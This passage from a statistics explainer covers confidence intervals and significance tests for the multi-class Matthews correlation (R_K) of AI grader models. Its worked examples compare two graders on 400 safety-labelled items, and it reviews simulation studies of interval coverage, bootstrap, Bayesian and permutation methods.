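$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+R}{1-R}.$$

The Fisher transform of R has derivative 1/(1 − R²), so applying the delta method a second time gives a standard error equal to that of R divided by 1 − R². *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* says the transformed correlation is closer to normally distributed than R, especially when the true correlation is near ±1, and notes that the transform has also helped with a weighted form of kappa.

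For grader A, z is 1.077. Its standard error is 0.0268/(1 − 0.792²) = 0.0720, so the interval on the z scale runs from 0.936 to 1.218. The inverse transform, R = (e^{2z} − 1)/(e^{2z} + 1), turns these limits into 0.733 and 0.839. The new interval reaches 0.059 below the estimate and 0.047 above it. Its width barely changes, but it moves down by about 0.006.

With 400 items and a score near 0.8, the choice of interval makes little practical difference. Itaya and colleagues prefer Fisher's z for a single two-class MCC because it had better coverage in their simulations. Tamura and colleagues call the multi-class comparison inconclusive. The z interval seems the better default for a high-scoring grader because it cannot extend past 1.

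### Why the textbook variance is wrong for labels

Many statistics books give the variance of Fisher's z as 1/(n − 3), whatever the correlation, but this shortcut doesn't suit columns of zeros and ones. It needs no derivatives, but *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* states that it requires the two variables to follow a bivariate normal distribution. Such variables are continuous, with bell-shaped distributions and a straight-line relationship.

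For normal data, the variance of a correlation R is about (1 − R²)²/n. The z transform divides this variance by (1 − R²)², which leaves 1/n. Replacing n with n − 3 is a small-sample refinement. Zepeda-Tello and colleagues give an example with 1,000 pairs of normal values and a correlation of 0.83. Their delta-method interval is 0.811 to 0.849, and the standard software interval, which matches the 1/(n − 3) formula, is 0.810 to 0.848.

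The estimated correlation has a different variance for class labels than for normal data. With two equally common classes and a grader that uses each label half the time, the standardised values x and y are all +1 or −1. The contribution xy − (R/2)(x² + y²) is therefore 1 − R for a correct label and −1 − R for a wrong one. The variance of these contributions is 1 − R², compared with (1 − R²)² for normal data. At a correlation of 0.83 with 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.018 for labels and 0.010 for normal data.

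After the z transform, the variance for these labels is 1/(n(1 − R²)). This matches the textbook value when R is zero, where *Power Comparisons in 2x2 Contingency Tables* (2019) also obtains 1/n for two-class data. But at R = 0.8 the correct variance is 2.8 times the textbook one, so a 95% interval based on the textbook variance would cover the true value only about 76% of the time, which is consistent with Itaya and colleagues' simulations.

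With more labels, the textbook interval can also be too wide. If a grader guesses at random among three equally common labels, the variance of its R_K is 1/(2n), which makes the textbook interval about 40% too wide. For grader A, the textbook interval is 0.752 to 0.826, which is too narrow, at 70% of the width of the proper z interval. There is no simple correction factor, because the right variance depends on the class mix and on which labels the grader confuses.

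### A grader that makes no mistakes

Suppose a grader labels all 400 items correctly. Then R_K is 1, and a_i = b_i for every class, so A_ij equals 1/D_a in every cell that contains items. Because the contributions are all equal, the estimated variance is zero and the simple interval runs from 1 to 1. This interval is too narrow, since a grader that sometimes errs can still label 400 items correctly. Fisher's z doesn't help, because z and its derivative are both infinite at R = 1.

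This happens because the formula uses observed shares in place of true ones, so a kind of mistake that did not occur in the sample is assigned a probability of zero. Zepeda-Tello and colleagues describe a related failure in epidemiology, in which the slope of a function is zero at one parameter value. Expanding around that value gives a variance of zero, which they call "a terrible approximation" for nearby values.

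One mistake is enough for the delta method to produce an interval, but the simple interval can extend past 1, the largest possible value of R_K. If the grader labels one safe item borderline and gets the other 399 right, R_K is 0.996 and the simple interval runs from 0.988 to 1.004. The z interval runs from 0.972 to 0.9994.

A good grader often makes no errors on a small test. In one of Itaya and colleagues' simulations, the true two-class MCC was 0.8, one item in ten was positive and each sample had 50 items. Out of a million samples, about 105,000 had an estimated MCC of exactly 1 and therefore no z interval. In another 5,000 or so, the MCC itself was undefined, mostly because the sample contained no positive items. R_K is also undefined when every item has the same reference label or the grader gives every item the same label, because D_b or D_a is then zero. Chicco and Jurman set the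 two-class score to 0 by convention in such cases, which gives an estimate but no standard error.

When a grader makes no mistakes, an evaluator can work from the error rate instead. A grader that mislabels 0.75% of items has about a 5% chance of getting 400 in a row right, so a perfect score on 400 items doesn't rule out an error rate that high. Near R_K = 1, each unit of error rate lowers R_K by about 1/D_b. The class mix in the 400-item example gives D_b = 0.625, so an error rate of 0.75% corresponds to an R_K of about 1 − 0.0075/0.625 = 0.988. For a perfect score on only 50 items, the same calculation gives an error rate of 5.8% and an R_K of about 0.91.

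## How is the difference between two graders estimated on the same items?

On the 400 items, grader A's R_K is 0.792 and grader B's is 0.680, a gap of 0.112. The two scores have standard errors of 0.027 and 0.032, but these don't determine the standard error of the gap, because both scores come from the same items.

### The variance of a difference

In the joint table, which has r × r × r cells, π_ijk is again the share of items with labels i from A, j from B and k from the reference. A's R_K depends only on i and k. If π_ijk grows slightly, A's score changes at the same rate whichever label B gave, and that rate is the item contribution from A's own confusion matrix. Write u_ik for A's contribution and v_jk for B's. The derivative of the difference with respect to π_ijk is then u_ik − v_jk, and the delta method gives

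$$\text{Var}(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)\approx\frac1n\left[\sum_{i,j,k}\pi_{ijk}(u_{ik}-v_{jk})^2-\Big(\sum_{i,j,k}\pi_{ijk}(u_{ik}-v_{jk})\Big)^2\right].$$

Multiplying out the squares turns this into

$$\text{Var}(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)\approx\frac{V_A+V_B-2C}{n},$$

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the two graders' contributions over the items, and C is their covariance:

$$C=\sum_{i,j,k}\pi_{ijk}u_{ik}v_{jk}-\Big(\sum_{i,j,k}\pi_{ijk}u_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i,j,k}\pi_{ijk}v_{jk}\Big).$$

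Tamura and colleagues derive the variance in this second form for macro MCC, micro MCC and R_K. V_A and V_B are the variances used for each grader's own interval. Only C requires knowing which labels the two graders gave to the same item. If the graders labelled two separate samples, C is zero and the two variances add.

C is easiest to understand for micro MCC, where it equals (r/(r − 1))² × (the share of items both graders got right − the product of their accuracies). In the example, both graders were right on 76% of items, while the product of their accuracies, 0.87 and 0.80, is about 70%. They were right together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, so C is positive and reduces the variance of the difference.

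### A shortcut

An evaluator doesn't have to build the joint table. With five labels it would have 125 cells, most of them empty in a test of a few hundred items. The first formula above is just the variance of u − v over the items, so the calculation needs only two columns of numbers:

1. Compute each grader's R_K and item contributions from its own confusion matrix.
2. Give every item its contribution from A and its contribution from B, and subtract.
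3. Take the standard deviation of these differences and divide by √n.

This is Miller's paired formula with item contributions in place of scores.

A's contributions are the ones behind its own interval. B's follow the same formula with 0.320 in place of 0.208, because its R_K is 0.680. A safe item that A labelled correctly and B called borderline gets 1.267 from A and −0.384 from B, a difference of 1.651. The mean difference over all items is 0.246. (This isn't the difference in R_K, because only the spread of the contributions has a meaning here.) The 400 items then divide as follows:

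| Items | Number | A's contribution minus B's | After subtracting the mean | Share of variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right, safe | 164 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.5% |
| Both right, borderline or harmful | 140 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 2.3% |
| Both wrong | 36 | 0.09 to 0.13 | −0.16 to −0.11 | 0.4% |
| Only A right | 44 | 1.65 to 1.82 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 64.7% |
| Only B right | 16 | −1.59 to −1.34 | −1.84 to −1.58 | 32.1% |

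The variance of the differences is 0.3713, so the standard error is √(0.3713/400) = 0.0305. The long formula gives the same result, with V_A = 0.2878, V_B = 0.4030 and C = 0.1598.

| Analysis | Difference in R_K | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As if the samples were separate | 0.112 | 0.0416 | 0.031 to 0.193 |
| Paired | 0.112 | 0.0305 | 0.052 to 0.172 |

The shortcut also works for macro and micro MCC. The difference is 0.113 for macro MCC, with a paired interval of 0.053 to 0.174, and 0.105 for micro MCC, with a paired interval of 0.049 to 0.161.

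The method also works for scores reweighted to another class mix, if the evaluator subtracts the reweighted contributions. With 98% safe items, the difference is 0.089, with a standard error of 0.032 and an interval from 0.026 to 0.151. The interval excludes zero, so the result still supports A's lead at that class mix.

### Why shared errors narrow the interval

The correlation between the two estimated scores is C/√(V_A V_B), or 0.47. Nearly all of it comes from shared errors. If A and B kept their confusion matrices but made mistakes independently within each reference class, the correlation would be 0.01 and the paired standard error would be 0.0413, barely below the unpaired 0.0416.

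Comparing two graders is more precise when they fail on the same items. An item that both graders get wrong gives almost no information about which is better, and in the table above, the 36 shared errors supply 0.4% of the variance. The graders are not independent, but the method assumes only that the items are independent draws. The multinomial model doesn't restrict how the labels within one item are related, so any pattern of agreement between A and B is a set of values for the π_ijk.

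If B is an exact copy of A, the difference is zero in every sample, and so is its standard error. When two graders tend to fail on different items, C can be negative. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to report.

The interval around the R_K difference can be very narrow even when both graders miss most harmful items, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that either grader is good.

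How much pairing helps depends on which two graders are compared. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* looked at more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to the variance of one model's score on many tests. For two models with equal variances, that means a correlation of about 0.5, close to the 0.47 here. This evidence is all about accuracy, so the rule could be further off for MCC when some classes are rare.

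Pairing seems to have helped less in a real example from Tamura and colleagues, who compared a neural network with board-certified dermatologists on about 2,000 classifications of skin lesions into six types. The network's R_K was 0.788 and the dermatologists' was 0.708, with a paired interval for the difference of 0.050 to 0.108. They don't report the correlation, but for micro MCC we can calculate it from the scores and the width of the interval, and it is roughly 0.2. There is presumably less overlap between the items that are hard for a network and those that are hard for a group of doctors than there is between two language models trained on similar text.

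To compare A and B as precisely as the paired study does, an unpaired study would need (V_A + V_B)/(V_A + V_B − 2C) = 1.86 times as many items per grader, or 744 instead of 400. Because each grader would score a different set of items, the study would need almost 1,490 reference labels instead of 400. When experts supply the reference labels, labeling is most of the cost of the study.

### Why two Fisher's z values can't be subtracted and transformed back

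Fisher's z improves the interval for a single high-scoring grader, but it can't be used the same way for the difference between two graders. One can transform both scores, subtract them and build an interval around the result, but the limits of that interval can't be transformed back into limits for the difference in MCC.

A's z is 1.077 and B's is 0.829, so the difference is 0.248. Transforming that back gives 0.243, more than twice the real difference of 0.112. In general,

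$$\tanh(z_A-z_B)=\frac{R_A-R_B}{1-R_AR_B},$$

where tanh is the inverse of Fisher's z. The denominator shrinks as the scores rise, so the error is worst for good graders. The underlying trouble is that a given gap in z corresponds to many different gaps in R. A gap of 0.248 in z takes a score from 0 to 0.243, from 0.680 to 0.792, or from 0.900 to 0.938. Knowing only the gap in z, nobody can recover the gap in R.

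The mistake appears in an online textbook page, *Confidence Interval, Difference between Independent Correlations (2 of 4)*, which compares correlations of 0.55 and 0.42 from separate samples. The page finds z limits of −0.15 and 0.49, converts them back to −0.15 and 0.45, and presents these as an interval for the difference between the correlations. If the two samples were the same size, a valid method (the second one below) would give about −0.11 to 0.38.

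Subtracting z values works for testing whether two scores are equal, because z_A equals z_B exactly when R_A equals R_B. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992) developed a test of this kind for two correlations from one sample. For A and B, the difference in z is 3.62 standard errors from zero, using the variances and covariance of the item contributions. The difference in R_K is 3.68 standard errors from zero. But a test of equality doesn't show how large the gap might be, which someone choosing between graders also wants to know.

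### The modified transform

Itaya and colleagues describe two remedies for two-class MCC. The first applies Fisher's z to half the difference. Since the difference x between two MCCs lies between −2 and 2, half of it lies between −1 and 1, where Fisher's z is defined. This gives

$$g(x)=\frac12\ln\frac{2+x}{2-x}.$$

The derivative of g is 2/(4 − x²), so the standard error on the new scale is the ordinary paired standard error multiplied by that factor. For A and B, g(0.112) = 0.0561 and the standard error is 0.0305 × 0.5016 = 0.0153. The limits on the new scale are 0.0261 and 0.0860. Transforming them back gives 0.052 to 0.172, which matches the simple interval to three decimals.

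Tamura and colleagues extend this transform, g, to the multi-class measures. It guarantees confidence limits between −2 and 2, but when two reasonable graders are compared, the limits would seldom fall outside that range anyway. Near zero, g is almost a straight line, so it barely changes the interval. Two graders with true scores of 0.97 and 0.98 would both have very lopsided sampling distributions, but the transform would have little effect because it depends only on the 0.01 difference between the scores, not on how close each is to 1.

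### Zou's method

Guang Yong Zou proposed the second remedy in *Toward using confidence intervals to compare correlations* (2007). It starts from the separate confidence intervals for the two correlations, which can be asymmetric, and otherwise needs only a way to account for the dependence between the two correlations.

The lower limit of an interval implies a standard error of its own, namely the distance from the estimate to that limit divided by 1.96. The upper limit implies another. The difference R_A − R_B is smallest when A's true score is low and B's is high, so the method uses A's lower distance and B's upper distance to set the lower limit of the difference. For the upper limit it uses the opposite pair. With ℓ and u for the limits of each grader's z interval, and ρ for the correlation between the two estimates, the limits of the difference are

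$$L=R_A-R_B-\sqrt{(R_A-\ell_A)^2+(u_B-R_B)^2-2\rho(R_A-\ell_A)(u_B-R_B)}$$

$$U=R_A-R_B+\sqrt{(u_A-R_A)^2+(R_B-\ell_B)^2-2\rho(u_A-R_A)(R_B-\ell_B)}.$$

Zou took ρ from a formula for normally distributed data. That formula is wrong for labels, so Itaya and colleagues use the delta method, which gives the 0.47 found above.

A's z interval is 0.733 to 0.839 and B's is 0.613 to 0.737. For the lower limit, the two distances are 0.0587 and 0.0574, and the square root is 0.0599. For the upper limit, they are 0.0470 and 0.0672, and the square root is 0.0613. The interval for the difference is therefore 0.052 to 0.173.

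If both separate intervals are symmetric, Zou's formulas reduce to the simple paired interval. With 400 items, A's and B's intervals are only mildly asymmetric, and that is why the three methods barely differ here. The same cell shares with only 50 items would give a different picture:

| Method | 400 items | 50 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple paired | 0.052 to 0.172 | −0.057 to 0.281 |
| Modified transform | 0.052 to 0.172 | −0.057 to 0.280 |
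| Zou | 0.052 to 0.173 | −0.072 to 0.303 |

Even at 50 items, the modified transform moves the limits by at most about 0.001. Zou's interval is 11% wider than the simple one. Simulating the coverage of both intervals can show whether the extra width is needed.

Donner and Zou (2002), in *Interval Estimation for a Difference Between Intraclass Kappa Statistics*, had already used the method without the correlation term to compare agreement in two separate groups of patients. In one example, two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis in 149 patients in Winnipeg and 69 in New Orleans. The simple interval for the difference in kappa was −0.481 to 0.112. The combined interval, which is asymmetric, was narrower, at −0.450 to 0.122, so the method doesn't always widen the interval.

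Zou's method fails if either grader labels every item correctly, because Fisher's z is infinite at a score of 1. The simple paired interval can still be computed, but it treats the perfect grader's score as known exactly, so all of its width comes from the other grader.

### Overlapping intervals

The paired and unpaired intervals for the difference between A and B are both well above zero, even though the graders' separate intervals overlap slightly, as the accuracy intervals did. A's simple interval is 0.739 to 0.845 and B's is 0.618 to 0.742. Readers often compare two graders by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, but a slight overlap doesn't rule out a clear difference.

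The overlap check fails because it adds the standard errors. Two intervals do not overlap only if the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 0.115 here, and the observed gap is 0.112. For two independent samples, the right threshold is 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 0.081, because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. Pairing the scores by item lowers the threshold to 0.060, so the overlap check requires a gap almost twice as large as necessary.

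If A and B were equally good, the paired test would wrongly show a difference about 5% of the time. With these standard errors and this correlation, the overlap check would do so about once in 6,000 tests, but it also misses many real differences. Zou calls this use of overlap a "common pitfall".

If two simple 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between the graders' scores is significant at the 5% level, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed SE_A + SE_B, whatever the correlation. If the intervals overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. An evaluator needs the paired labels to find out, and a reader who has only the published scores usually can't get them.

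### How many items are needed

The paired variance also shows how large a test has to be. Let V = V_A + V_B − 2C, so that the standard error of the difference is √(V/n). Suppose the true difference is δ. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level needs the estimate to exceed 1.96 standard errors in 80% of samples. The estimate falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below δ in 80% of samples, so δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

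$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

With V = 0.3713, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 requires 1,166 items. An unpaired study would need 2,169 items for each grader, or 4,338 reference labels in total. The existing 400 items give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.085.

A sample of 571 items, which gives an interval extending 0.05 either side of the estimate, is too small to reliably detect a true difference of 0.05. If the true difference is 0.05, about half of all such samples would give an estimate below 0.05 and an interval that includes zero.

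Miller gives the same kind of formula for average scores, but the worked example contains an error. It assumes that two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and that the correlation between them is 0.5. The covariance is then 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but Miller gives 1/9. Using 1/9, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 969 questions, and advises that new tests have at least 1,000. With the correct variance, 727 questions are enough under the same assumptions.

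The best way to estimate V before a study is to run a pilot in which both graders label the same items, though a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. In the 400-item example, 97% of V comes from the 60 items on which exactly one grader was right. If another sample had 50 or 70 such items, V would change by about a sixth. Planning for about 1,400 items rather than 1,166 would be safer because it allows for this kind of error.

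Without a pilot, a study can approximate V as q/D_b² if both graders are fairly accurate and use the labels in about the reference proportions. Here q is the share of items on which exactly one grader is right, and D_b is 0.625 for the class mix of the example. To detect a difference of 0.05, the study would need about 400 items if q is 5% and about 1,200 if q is 15%. Comparing two versions of the same grader, which rarely disagree, therefore takes far fewer items than comparing two unrelated graders.

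Software for planning tests mostly deals with accuracy. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a closed-form calculation for two proportions and a simulation in which the user sets the fraction of items whose difficulty is shared across the models. For MCC, an evaluator can run a similar simulation by drawing items with all three labels together from a pilot's joint table.

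When a grader is a language model whose answers vary between runs, part of V comes from that randomness. An evaluator can reduce this part without adding items by running each grader several times on every item, averaging the item's contributions over the runs, and then taking the differences as before. Taking a majority vote instead would in effect create a new grader with its own MCC. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, averaging the answers cuts the gap that two typical models need for significance on HumanEval from 8 points to between 2 and 4 in a paired comparison. With neither pairing nor averaging, they would need about 11. Averaging may help less for graders that pick from three labels, since their answers may vary less between runs than those of models that write code. Extra runs need no new reference labels, so they are worth trying before adding items.

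## How accurate are the intervals with small test sets and rare labels?

The delta method needs a large sample, but no formula gives the size at which it becomes reliable, so researchers check it by simulation. They choose the true cell shares, draw many samples of a given size and measure the coverage of the resulting intervals.

### Two classes

Itaya and colleagues drew a million samples in each of their settings. Either 10% or 50% of the items were positive, the true MCC was 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and samples had between 50 and 10,000 items. The grader was always as accurate on positive items as on negative ones. Intervals for a single MCC did worst when positives were rare and the grader was good. These are the coverage rates of nominal 95% intervals with 10% positives and a true MCC of 0.8:

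| Items | Untransformed | Fisher's z | Fisher's z with variance 1/(n−3) | Samples with no z interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 85.8% | 94.1% | 62.3% | 109,812 |
| 100 | 90.6% | 96.0% | 57.5% | 9,496 |
| 500 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 57.1% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 57.8% | 0 |

The textbook variance is wrong at every sample size, so adding items doesn't fix its intervals. Coverage for the other two methods approaches 95% as the test set grows, and Fisher's z seems to get close with far fewer items.

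At 50 items, however, the first two percentages come from different sets of samples, because Itaya and colleagues left out any sample for which they could not compute an interval. They excluded the 5,258 samples with an undefined MCC for both methods, but excluded the 104,554 with a perfect score only for Fisher's z. For the untransformed method, those perfect-score samples counted as failures, because their interval runs from 1 to 1 and misses the true value of 0.8.

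The published figures are enough to redo the comparison with one rule for both methods:

| Samples with a perfect score | Untransformed | Fisher's z |
|---|---:|---:|
| As published | 85.8% | 94.1% |
| Left out for both | 95.9% | 94.1% |
| Counted as failures for both | 85.8% | 84.2% |

In this setting, Fisher's z has an advantage only if we exclude the samples for which it can't produce an interval. Counting those samples as failures is fairer, because an evaluator whose grader gets a perfect score still needs an interval.

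Fisher's z has better coverage than the untransformed interval in less extreme settings. At 100 items, its coverage is 95.1% even when perfect scores count as misses, compared with 90.6% for the untransformed interval. At 50 items and a true MCC of 0.6, the corresponding coverages are 95.1% and 91.3%.

### Three classes

Tamura and colleagues drew 100,000 samples per setting, with 50, 100, 400 or 800 items. For single MCCs they used four sets of cell shares. With equally common classes and a fairly good grader, the untransformed intervals for macro MCC and R_K covered 92% to 93% at 50 items. The worst results came from their third scenario, in which class 1 holds 6% of the items and the grader finds a third of them:

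| Items | Macro MCC | Macro MCC, Fisher's z | R_K | R_K, Fisher's z |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 83.5% | 85.0% | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| 100 | 87.2% | 88.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| 400 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

For a single score, the Fisher's z interval is a better choice than the untransformed interval whenever it exists, although Tamura and colleagues call the comparison "inconclusive". In their results for R_K, its coverage was closer to 95% in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenario and sample size, and the same is true for macro MCC. The one exception was at 800 items, where the two intervals differed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

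The transform does little for macro MCC when a class is rare, though. It corrects for a skewed distribution, but the main problem here is that the cell for correctly graded class 1 items is often empty. On average, a sample of 50 contains three class 1 items, and the grader gets one of them right. In 36% of samples it gets none right, and the delta method then computes the variance as if the grader could never get one right. That cell affects macro MCC much more than it affects R_K. About 4.5% of samples contain no class 1 items, which leaves macro MCC undefined unless the evaluator sets the missing class's score by convention.

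### Differences between two graders

Paired intervals are more accurate. In the hardest of Tamura and colleagues' four paired settings, more than three quarters of the items belong to one class and one grader is clearly better than the other. With 50 items, the simple interval for the difference contained the true difference 89.7% of the time for macro MCC and 92.1% for R_K. With 400 items, both figures were about 94.7%. When the classes were equally common, coverage was about 93.7% even with 50 items.

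The graders in these four settings are weak, however. In three of them, neither grader has an R_K above 0.40, and in the fourth the better grader has about 0.53. Graders like A and B, with R_K of 0.79 and 0.68, make fewer mistakes, so their error rates are harder to estimate from a sample of the same size. Itaya and colleagues tested pairs of good graders only with two classes.

Tamura and colleagues also tried the modified transform, which applies Fisher's z to half the difference. It raised coverage by less than half a percentage point in every setting for macro MCC and R_K. In Itaya and colleagues' two-class simulations, the gain was always less than one point. They found it hard to choose between this transform and Zou's method. But the modified transform gives nearly the same coverage as the simple interval, so the practical choice is between the simple interval and Zou's method.

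With equally common classes and 50 items, the simple interval covered 93.2% to 93.8%, and Zou's covered 94.4% to 97.2%. In the two-class setting most like A and B, where the true MCCs are 0.8 and 0.6, the simple interval covered 93.7% and Zou's covered 95.8%. Some of the extra width that Zou's method adds at 50 items is therefore useful.

Zou's method is less attractive when 10% of items are positive and both graders have an MCC of 0.8. At 100 items, its intervals had 98.9% coverage instead of the intended 95%, so they were much wider than necessary. At 50 items, it produced no interval in 150,903 of the million samples, nearly always because at least one grader had a perfect score. With 500 items and balanced classes, coverage for all three methods was within 0.2 percentage points of 95%. Tamura and colleagues did not test Zou's method, so its coverage with three or more classes is an open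 question.

### Why the number of items is a poor guide

The standard error depends mostly on the mistakes, so a test with many items can still contain little information about the score if it has few mistakes. In Itaya and colleagues' worst setting, a sample of 50 has five positive items and about two mistakes on average, and two mistakes are too few to estimate the standard error well.

In *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026) simulated two classifiers with precisions of 0.5 and 0.6 and recalls of 0.8 and 0.9. With 50 items, 20 of them positive, a permutation test detected the difference in F1 in 25% of runs. With 1,000 items, still only 20 of them positive, it did so in 19%, so the 950 extra negative items did not improve detection.

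Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that a test set needs 138 positive items to estimate a recall of 0.90 to within 0.05. If one item in ten is positive, the evaluator has to label about 1,380 items.

The difference between two graders depends mostly on the items that exactly one of them gets right. A and B have 60 such items in 400, but would have only seven or eight in 50. Two versions of the same grader may have far fewer. Suppose one version is better than the other and they give different labels to 2% of items. On a 100-item test, they have a 13% chance of agreeing on every item. The estimated difference and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true difference. Coverage therefore can't exceed 87%.

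If the two versions are equally good, that interval counts as a success because it contains the true difference, zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) makes this point about ordinary bootstrap and Student intervals for average scores. So a simulation with equally good versions can make the collapse look harmless.

If two graders agree on all 100 items, an evaluator can still bound the difference in R_K. The data are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 3%. With the class mix of the 400-item example, that rate allows a difference of roughly 0.05 in either direction.

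Empty cells are not always a problem. Six of the 27 cells in A and B's joint table are empty, but all six are for items that both graders mislabel, each with a different wrong label. Such items provide little evidence about which grader is better, so adding a few would hardly change the interval.

### The case against normal approximations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using intervals based on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. These include delta-method intervals, and they name MCC among the affected measures. Their main evidence concerns accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

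They recommend Bayesian intervals instead. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and updates it with the observed labels. The middle 95% of the updated distribution is a credible interval. In their experiments, these intervals had almost exactly the right coverage for accuracy, F1 and paired differences in accuracy.

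Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumed, which weakens this evidence because a correctly computed credible interval then has the right average coverage by construction. When they repeated the accuracy experiments with other distributions and with fixed true values, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide but generally did no worse than the usual ones. When two models were equally accurate, the paired Bayesian and normal intervals had very similar coverage.

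Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees that the standard methods fail on small tests but disputes Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian remedy. In simulations of paired right-or-wrong scores, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and keeps those that fit the data, and fewer guesses fit as the data accumulate.

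Bonett and Price's formula adds one to the number of items only A got right and one to the number only B got right, then applies the normal approximation. It applies directly to micro MCC, which is rescaled accuracy. For A and B it gives an interval of 0.048 to 0.161, almost identical to the simple interval. With 50 items and the same shares, it gives −0.07 to 0.27, which is 9% wider than the simple interval. Its width stays positive even when the graders never disagree. R_K has no equivalent formula yet.

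Bowyer and colleagues' experiments used at most 100 items, so they don't test the "few hundred" in their title. Tamura and colleagues' results suggest that the delta method is adequate for R_K with 400 items, even when the classes are uneven. Both groups have good reason to distrust it below about 100 items.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the variance formula with resampling. The evaluator draws n items at random from the test set, with replacement, keeping each item's three labels together, and computes the difference in R_K on the new set. After several thousand repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the differences.

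The bootstrap needs no derivatives and works for any version of MCC, but it has the same basic weakness as the delta method, because it can't account for kinds of mistakes that didn't occur in the sample. If the two graders agree on every item, every resampled difference is zero. If only three of 50 items belong to a rare class, about 4.5% of resamples contain none of them.

Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases. With paired right-or-wrong scores, no bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage, even at 100 items, and Arawjo advises against using them with fewer than 100. The Python library *evalci* reports a bootstrap interval for every paired comparison. Its author checked the coverage with 200 synthetic trials, which are too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 93%.

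Anglin proposes adding one invented item to each cell of the confusion matrix before bootstrapping an interval for F1. With 10% positives and 30 to 100 items, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, while the modified version almost always reached 95% or more. Anglin tested this on a single classifier with a four-cell table. With three labels, a joint table of the true label and both classifiers' outputs has 27 cells, so the method would add 27 invented items, nearly as many as the real items in a test set of 30.

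### A Bayesian model of the joint table

The same difficulty affects the most natural Bayesian method for paired MCCs. Its prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Bowyer and colleagues use one for the four cells behind F1. With the joint table, the updated distribution is

$$\pi\mid\text{data}\sim\text{Dirichlet}(n_{ijk}+\alpha),$$

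where α is the number of invented items that the prior adds to each cell. The evaluator draws a few thousand sets of shares from this distribution, computes both R_Ks for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The method has two clear advantages. It gives an interval after a perfect score, and no cell has a probability of exactly zero.

But setting α to 1, the usual "uninformative" choice, adds 27 items that both graders label at random, which is 35% of the total when there are 50 real items. If those 50 items have the same shares as the 400-item example, A's R_K falls from 0.79 to about 0.51 and B's from 0.68 to about 0.44, and the difference between them falls from 0.112 to 0.070. The interval would run from roughly −0.10 to 0.24, compared with −0.06 to 0.28 for the simple method. Even with 400 real items, A's R_K falls to 0.74. With five labels instead of three, the prior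 would add 125 items.

A smaller α reduces this pull. If α is 1/27, the prior adds only one item in total, but cells that are empty in the data then have almost no probability, and the interval behaves much like a bootstrap. Bowyer and colleagues got good results with four cells, but those results don't show what α should be for 27. An evaluator who uses this model should report the interval for at least two values of α. If the conclusion changes with α, there isn't enough data to support it.

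### A permutation test

A permutation test measures how easily the observed difference could arise if the graders were interchangeable. For each item, the evaluator swaps A's and B's labels with probability 1/2, leaving the reference label alone. Recomputing the difference in R_K after each round of swaps shows how large it tends to be by chance. The p-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

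*evalci* has a version for average scores that flips the sign of each item's score difference. That shortcut doesn't work for R_K, so the code has to swap the labels themselves and recompute both scores.

Swapping labels has no effect on items where the graders agree. If they disagree on d items, there are 2^d possible swap patterns, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^d. With five such items it is 0.0625, so the swap test needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level. The delta method lacks this safeguard and can give a significant result with only four or five.

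For micro MCC, the permutation test reduces to McNemar's exact test, which compares how many items each grader alone got right. Grader A alone was right on 44 items and the other grader alone on 16, which gives a p-value of 0.0004. With 50 items, the split would be about 6 to 2, which gives a p-value of 0.29.

The permutation test is exact at any sample size, but only for the hypothesis that the graders are fully interchangeable. Two graders can have the same R_K and make different mistakes, for example if one flags too much and the other too little. The test's error rate for the hypothesis of equal R_Ks is then only approximate. Dividing the difference in R_K by its standard error in every permutation fixes this in large samples. The test also gives no confidence interval, because there is no simple way to alter the labels so that the graders' R_Ks differ by a chosen amount.

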